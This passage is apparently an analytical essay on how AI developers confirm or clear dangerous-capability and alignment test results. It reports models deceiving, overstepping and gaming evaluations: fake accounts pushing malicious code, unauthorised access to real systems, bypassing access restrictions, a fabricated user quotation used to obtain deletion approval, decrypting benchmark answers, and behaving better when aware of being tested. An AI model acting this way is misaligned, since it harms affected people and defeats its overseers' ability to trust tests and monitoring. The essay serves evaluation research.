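OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5 in August 2025. A year later, it was still "treating" new models as High in biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Update*. The closest thing to a confirmatory test was the Active Site trial of leading mid-2025 models, which was too small to rule out a moderate uplift. Neither company appears to have relaxed its safeguards because of the trial.

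OpenAI's screening tests were also inconclusive. Astra scored above the alert thresholds for virology questions (56%, threshold 31%) and unpublished laboratory protocols (48%, threshold 36%), but below the threshold for published protocols (41%, threshold 54%).

Developers have understandable reasons for leaving the question open. A new model usually replaces the old one within months, and the answer seems less urgent once safeguards are in place. A model's ability to help with biological weapons is also harder to confirm than its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Experts can let a model attack real software in a laboratory and check whether the attack worked, but nobody can safely do the equivalent with a pathogen.

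But a developer that never follows up its flags can't learn how often those flags are correct. If Claude Opus 4 was harmless, its case would be useful evidence that Anthropic's tests flag models too early. Confirming that a later model is dangerous doesn't provide that evidence, because the later model is more capable. For example, Astra's attacks are little evidence of whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed its safeguards seven months earlier.

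A provisional label can also make it unclear which promises apply. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticizes the company for treating Claude Opus 4 as a level-three model without having publicly defined level four. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. That reply answers the charge that Anthropic broke the policy in force at the time, but not the complaint that it had weakened its promise.

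### When a negative screen settles the matter

Several frameworks let developers stop testing after a reassuring result, and under OpenAI's 2025 framework a negative result can also apply to other models. If OpenAI finds that a model is below the High threshold, versions of that model that OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability.

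The way a developer counts refusals can turn a positive result into a negative one. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, with an alert threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it declined to answer about 16 questions. Counting every refusal as correct raises the score to 90%, and Astra would have reached the threshold by answering about 10 of the 16 correctly. OpenAI reports both figures and uses the higher one, which is safer when a refusal may hide what the model knows.

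A negative result also depends on where the developer put the threshold. To check whether Astra was Critical in biology, OpenAI used four tests based on laboratory data, and the model scored below the threshold on all of them. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, for example, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. But OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, expects to change them, and says most were difficult to set. It chose them after internal discussions and expert advice, including a survey of 14 outside experts for three of the four tests. For now, the results are stronger evidence that Astra has improved little over its predecessor at these tasks than that it is safely below the danger level.

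Astra scored 0% on a test of identifying which of several designed proteins would bind to a target, although the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. OpenAI retired the test partly because some interim versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a label in the test's files. That flaw would raise scores, so it doesn't explain the drop to zero. A developer that checked only whether the score was below the threshold would have had no reason to investigate the drop.

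### One model, two standards of proof

OpenAI treated uncertainty about two of GPT-5.3-Codex's abilities differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* explains that the company treated this coding model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough to qualify. For long-range autonomy, the ability to work through a long series of actions without human direction, the company relied on the lack of evidence that the model had the ability. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the model "did not demonstrate" this ability in proxy tests, and that expert judgement confirmed the result.

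The difference mattered because OpenAI believed its framework required safeguards against misbehavior by a model rated High in cyber capability only if the model was also autonomous. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework had no such condition and alleged that OpenAI had broken a California law requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

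OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The framework's description of the risk includes the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which gives OpenAI's position some support. But the list of required safeguards beside it includes protection against misalignment during large-scale internal use, without mentioning autonomy, so the critics' reading seems more natural. California's attorney general declined to comment on whether there was an investigation.

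OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. If it had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would probably have had to add the safeguards.

### Benchmark scores as a pass mark

A developer can go further and use a benchmark score to decide whether to release a model. In August 2025, xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, published a Risk Management Framework that set two numerical limits. These were a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure, and an answer rate below 1 in 20 on "restricted queries", which cover dangerous topics.

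Fixed limits have the advantage that outsiders can check whether the company kept to them, which is much harder when the rule is a holistic judgement. But the limits must also be based on a test that measures the danger. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model could lie in 49% of the test's cases and still pass.

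The limit on restricted queries is stricter, but a persistent attacker could still get an answer. Suppose a model answers 4% of harmful requests. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who tries 50 wordings of the same request has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. In practice, the model might always refuse some requests and always answer others, regardless of wording, so the real risk could be lower or higher than 87%.

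xAI did not apply its own limit consistently, according to the version of the post on LessWrong. The company wrote that the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, raised no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the framework had no exception for coding models. An exception might have been sensible, but a company that can add one after seeing the score no longer has a fixed limit.

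xAI has since rewritten the framework. The December 2025 version from xAI and the current one, which xAI (2026) issued on 30 June, both sort the behaviours to test into three groups: how easily people can abuse the model, harmful tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities with both good and bad uses. The 2025 limits are therefore a record of what xAI once proposed and not a safe guide to its current rules. Its testing has also gone beyond those two scores. For Grok 4.20, outside evaluators tested an early version with a focus on catastrophic risks, as xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes.

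### Asking the staff

By early 2026, Anthropic's rule-out tests for automated AI research were no longer reassuring. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic therefore relied partly on a survey of its own staff to judge whether the model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 had also included a staff survey, listed after two sets of automated research tasks.

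Staff who use a model every day have some evidence that benchmarks don't provide. They see how it handles unclear instructions, long projects and its own mistakes, all of which affect whether it could replace a researcher. But they work for the company whose release depends on the answer, and they share many of the same assumptions, so asking more of them doesn't correct any errors they have in common.

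METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judged the evidence in Anthropic's subsequent Risk Report inadequate. Anthropic wanted to use the survey to show that its staff saw less than a 50% chance that Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The review also found that one respondent had never directly answered that question. METR wrote its review assuming that Anthropic would correct the report to make this clear.

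Even a unanimous answer would not have ruled out danger, because every respondent could have put the chance at 40% and still been below 50%. A survey meant to rule out danger should ask for each person's probability and set a much lower limit, such as 5%.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also criticised Anthropic for going ahead based on a staff survey after its rule-out tests had stopped working. He thought the company was right to release the model under its existing protections, and he considered every other developer's system worse. But he objected to the process because it could produce a wrong answer next time.

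Anthropic had largely conceded the point about subjectivity and did not base its case on the survey alone. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 also covers the safeguards that would stop the model from working against the company. This approach depends less on proving that the model lacks an ability, because safeguards can protect against a capable model too. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version but made them available to its technical staff and an internal team that challenges its safety arguments, and planned to show them to some outside reviewers.

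By May 2026, Anthropic could clear some models by comparing them with a stronger model it had already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Any mistake in the assessment of the stronger model carries over to every model that Anthropic clears this way.

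## Is the second test independent of the first?

A second test adds information only to the extent that it fails for different reasons from the first. In the running example, if both tests raise false alarms on the same cases, the proportion of confirmed flags that are correct could fall from 90% to 30%. Forensic toxicologists reduce this problem by using a confirmatory test that relies on a different chemical principle from the screening test.

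AI evaluators have no such rule, and their tests can share errors in at least four ways. Both tests may look for the same danger and overlook another. The reviewer may see the machine's answer before making a judgement. The developer may have trained the model to pass. The model may recognise both tests as tests.

### Shared blind spots

Evaluators usually derive both tests from one threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. A developer that worries mainly about novices getting stuck on laboratory work may screen with questions about troubleshooting and confirm with a trial of novices. Neither test would detect an AI model that mainly helps trained biologists choose better designs.

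Evaluators add some dangers to the threat model only after an accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. A score for the exercise would have recorded only whether the model got the data. The institute has since simulated the situation to test GPT-6 Astra.

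Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched its own records. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. It found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR.

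Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This process found the four known incidents and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, but a process that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. If an incident left none of the expected signs, the scan would not have flagged it and Claude would not have reviewed it.

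Using one Claude model to check another may add another shared error, favouritism towards Claude. Anthropic tested for this by asking Claude models to grade transcripts of bad behaviour, sometimes telling the models that Claude had written the transcripts. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when told this, but only by 0.1 points out of 10, which is too small to matter much. The experiment can't detect mistakes that a model makes whether or not it is told that Claude wrote the transcript.

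Two tests can also miss the same problem because the models running them have similar limits in ability. Anthropic had used older models to look for loopholes in its computer-use training environments, and they missed some that more capable models could exploit. A second check by a model of similar ability might have missed the same ones. Anthropic later found that weaker models discovered more loopholes when given much more computing power and better instructions.

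### Seeing the machine's answer first

People tend to settle near the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 people who labelled texts that had more than one plausible label. Suggestions from a language model made people more confident but not faster. People adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels, and language models scored higher when graded against the resulting labels. A developer that checks its judge against reviewers who have already seen the judge's verdict will overestimate the judge's accuracy in the same way.

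Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

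Forensic scientists have studied the problem for longer, largely because of work by the cognitive psychologist Itiel Dror. In a 2006 experiment, Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that he or she had declared a match about five years earlier. The examiners did not know this and were told that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three now said the same prints did not match, one could not decide and only one repeated the original verdict. Five examiners are too few to estimate how common such reversals are.

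A later experiment is closer to AI review. During the normal casework of 23 examiners, Dror and colleagues (2012) changed the order of the candidate prints returned by a computer search. The examiners made more false matches near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. A queue of transcripts sorted by a judge's score could affect reviewers in the same way.

In 2015, Dror and colleagues proposed a remedy called linear sequential unmasking, in which an examiner receives information in a fixed order. The examiner first studies the print from the crime scene and records its features, and only then sees the suspect's print. After that, the examiner may revise the first analysis within limits, but must document any changes. The examiner does not see information irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession.

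An AI developer could copy this with fairly little effort. Reviewers would read each transcript without the judge's score, reasons or highlighted passages, and record a verdict. They would then see the judge's reasons and could change their verdict, and the developer would keep both versions. To hide which transcripts the judge had flagged, the developer would also have to mix in some that the judge had passed. Adding one passed transcript for every flagged one in the running example would double the reading, from about 98 hours to 195. Adding fewer would take less time but make it easier for reviewers to guess which transcripts had been flagged.

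Blind review can make the final decision worse if the reviewer has no chance to revise the verdict after seeing the screening test's output. A reviewer could easily overlook the one command that mattered in an AI agent's transcript hundreds of pages long. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists who saw the AI's scores and marks found more cancers than pairs of radiologists who didn't. The blind verdict is the one to use for measuring the judge's errors, but the revised verdict is usually the better basis for action.

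### Training against the screen

Developers use the failures they find to improve the next version. This can make a model safer, but it also makes a pass on the same test weaker evidence of safety, because the model may have learned to handle that kind of test specifically.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to redirect an AI agent. It then tested the model with attacks from the same programme. The model's resistance rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about 18-fold. The improvement was only about threefold on a set of attacks from an outside company, Gray Swan, where an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different scenarios and ways of counting, so training may not explain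 the whole gap, but the outside result is the better guide to how Astra would fare against an unfamiliar attacker.

A developer can weaken a test by using it to choose which model to release, even without training on it. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which misbehaves in 5% of cases, and releases the one that does best on a 100-case test. That version has about a 53% chance of showing at most one failure on the test, but it would still average five failures on 100 new cases.

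Held-out tests, which the developer keeps out of training and selection, are the usual remedy. In OpenAI's fixed tests of whether Astra would refuse harmful requests, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to make training data. OpenAI also built some alignment tests after Astra's training had finished. In one, Astra was supposed to respect a warning or access restriction that it met during office work. It looked for a way around the warning or restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor. The result is good evidence of improvement because OpenAI could not have trained on the test. It is also good evidence that the problem remains.

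A held-out test doesn't stay held out for long. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) points out that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in real use into tests, and then work to improve the scores. A developer could set aside a few tests and never use their results to fix or choose a model, but a serious failure on one of them would be hard to ignore. More realistically, the developer could fix the problem and then write a new test before claiming that the fix worked.

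### Can models tell a test from real use?

An AI model may behave differently because it recognises a test, whereas a blood sample contains the same antibodies in a screening test and a confirmatory test, and a bag of powder doesn't change when an officer tests it.

The Volkswagen emissions case is a closer comparison than laboratories are. In 2015, US regulators announced that the company had installed software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would have confirmed the false result. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on real roads. Volkswagen designed its software to detect tests, but a model can learn to recognise them without anyone intending it.

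Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three main ways, the simplest of which is to ask the model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real-use transcript ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. These figures are closer to an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself, because the question prompted it to look.

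A second way is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research did this for Astra in scenarios designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. OpenAI made a similar count when it simulated Astra's use on 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff.

The third way is to examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic has an AI investigator translate this activity into words, and a judge then scores how strongly the model's choices seem to depend on thinking it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) compares the results for recent models.

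| Model | Setting | What counted as awareness | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Apollo's scenarios | Remarks in reasoning | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, next setting down | Apollo's scenarios | Remarks in reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5, same setting | Apollo's scenarios | Remarks in reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | Remarks in reasoning | 9.6% |
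| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | Remarks in reasoning | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal activity linked to a choice | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal activity linked to a choice | 35% |

The rates are comparable only within a setting, and in each setting the newer model was more aware of being tested. In simulated coding work, Astra remarked much less often on being tested than it did in Apollo's scenarios, probably because the coding tasks came from real users.

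Remarks in a model's reasoning understate how often it is aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that the model mentioned being tested in 1.1% of its turns in an automated audit. In another 6.5%, its internal activity suggested awareness but its words did not. Someone who only read the text would therefore have found about one in seven of the clear cases. The internal method also missed cases, detecting awareness in only about a quarter of the turns where the model mentioned being tested (0.3 of 1.1 percentage points).

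A drop in how often a model mentions being tested isn't necessarily good news. During part of the training of OpenAI's o3, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that part included no alignment tasks. In one test about falsifying records, later training cut the model's reasoning about grading and oversight from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model had started behaving well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing down its other reasons.

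### What awareness does to the results

Recognising a test and acting differently because of it are separate, and researchers know much less about the latter. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

The most direct method is to change what the model believes and keep the task the same. peralice did this in a quick experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on one task. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same statement made little difference (57% against 53%). The result comes from a single task, and peralice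 calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises as a test could understate its cheating about fivefold.

Other evidence suggests that test awareness has smaller or uneven effects. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, but that this had changed its behaviour only modestly. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of awareness in the April 2026 assessment, the model cooperated more with misuse, but its rate of deception changed little. So a developer can't correct every score by the same amount.

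Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more capable or more dangerous than it is. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model identified the web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of danger. But the institute notes that other developers' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before doing harm, so a model's belief that it is in a test does not guarantee safety.

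Apollo's results for Astra are hard to interpret for this reason. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one scenario, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Although this would normally count as a huge improvement, Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

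Further testing by experts does not solve the problem if their scenarios contain the same clues that the model is being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested after the hacking incident, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training and better recognition of tests would both produce fewer attacks, so running more of the same tests can't show which explanation is right.

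### What outside evaluators add

An outside organisation may have different assumptions and less interest in a favourable result, but how independent its test is depends on the evidence it gets. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic to assess how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

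Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while Anthropic checked it. Such a review can expose weak reasoning, but if Anthropic's tests had missed a behaviour, the reviewers would have had no way to find it. Anthropic has announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and the reviewers expect different terms for future work.

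Outsiders contribute most when they design and run their own tests, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Astra. Even a request for data can help. While preparing to share records with METR, Anthropic found the transcripts it had missed. But having an outsider run the test is not enough on its own to address evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise an outsider's artificial scenario as easily as the developer's.

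### Evidence from internals and from real use

Examining a model's internal activity comes closest to the toxicologists' second principle, because a model could write nothing about being tested and still show internal signs of recognizing the test. Mythos 5.1 behaved well in one long conversation with a simulated user who had become dependent on it, and nobody mentioned grading. But the investigator's readings of the model's internal activity described the conversation as a scoring exercise. Anthropic found several such patterns.

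These readings have their own sources of error. A Claude model did the investigating, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts, so the findings don't measure how common the patterns are overall. The activity also came from an early version of the model. Suppressing awareness and rerunning the test is more informative than only looking for awareness, because it shows whether the behaviour changes. But it requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

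Records of real use lack the clues that let a model recognize a test. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found a case in which Fable 5.1 needed a user's approval to delete something and supplied a quotation the user had never written. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, so a test with a few hundred scenarios would probably have missed them. But this evidence is available only after people have started using the model, and an automated judge usually has to find it. Any blind spot in that judge will affect the results from real use as well as those from tests.

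OpenAI's simulation is a compromise that replays real coding tasks with a new model before release, while another model imitates the tools. When a judge had to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, about 53% fewer than its predecessor's 73. The reduction was slightly larger (57%) when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested. This makes awareness of being tested a less likely explanation for the improvement, although the models could have recognised a test without mentioning it.

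None of this helps much with biological weapons, because a developer can't wait for real misuse to find out whether a test was right. An uplift trial may be the best substitute. People with a real laboratory problem ask the model ordinary questions over several weeks, so it has fewer clues that it is being tested than it would in an exam or an invented scenario.
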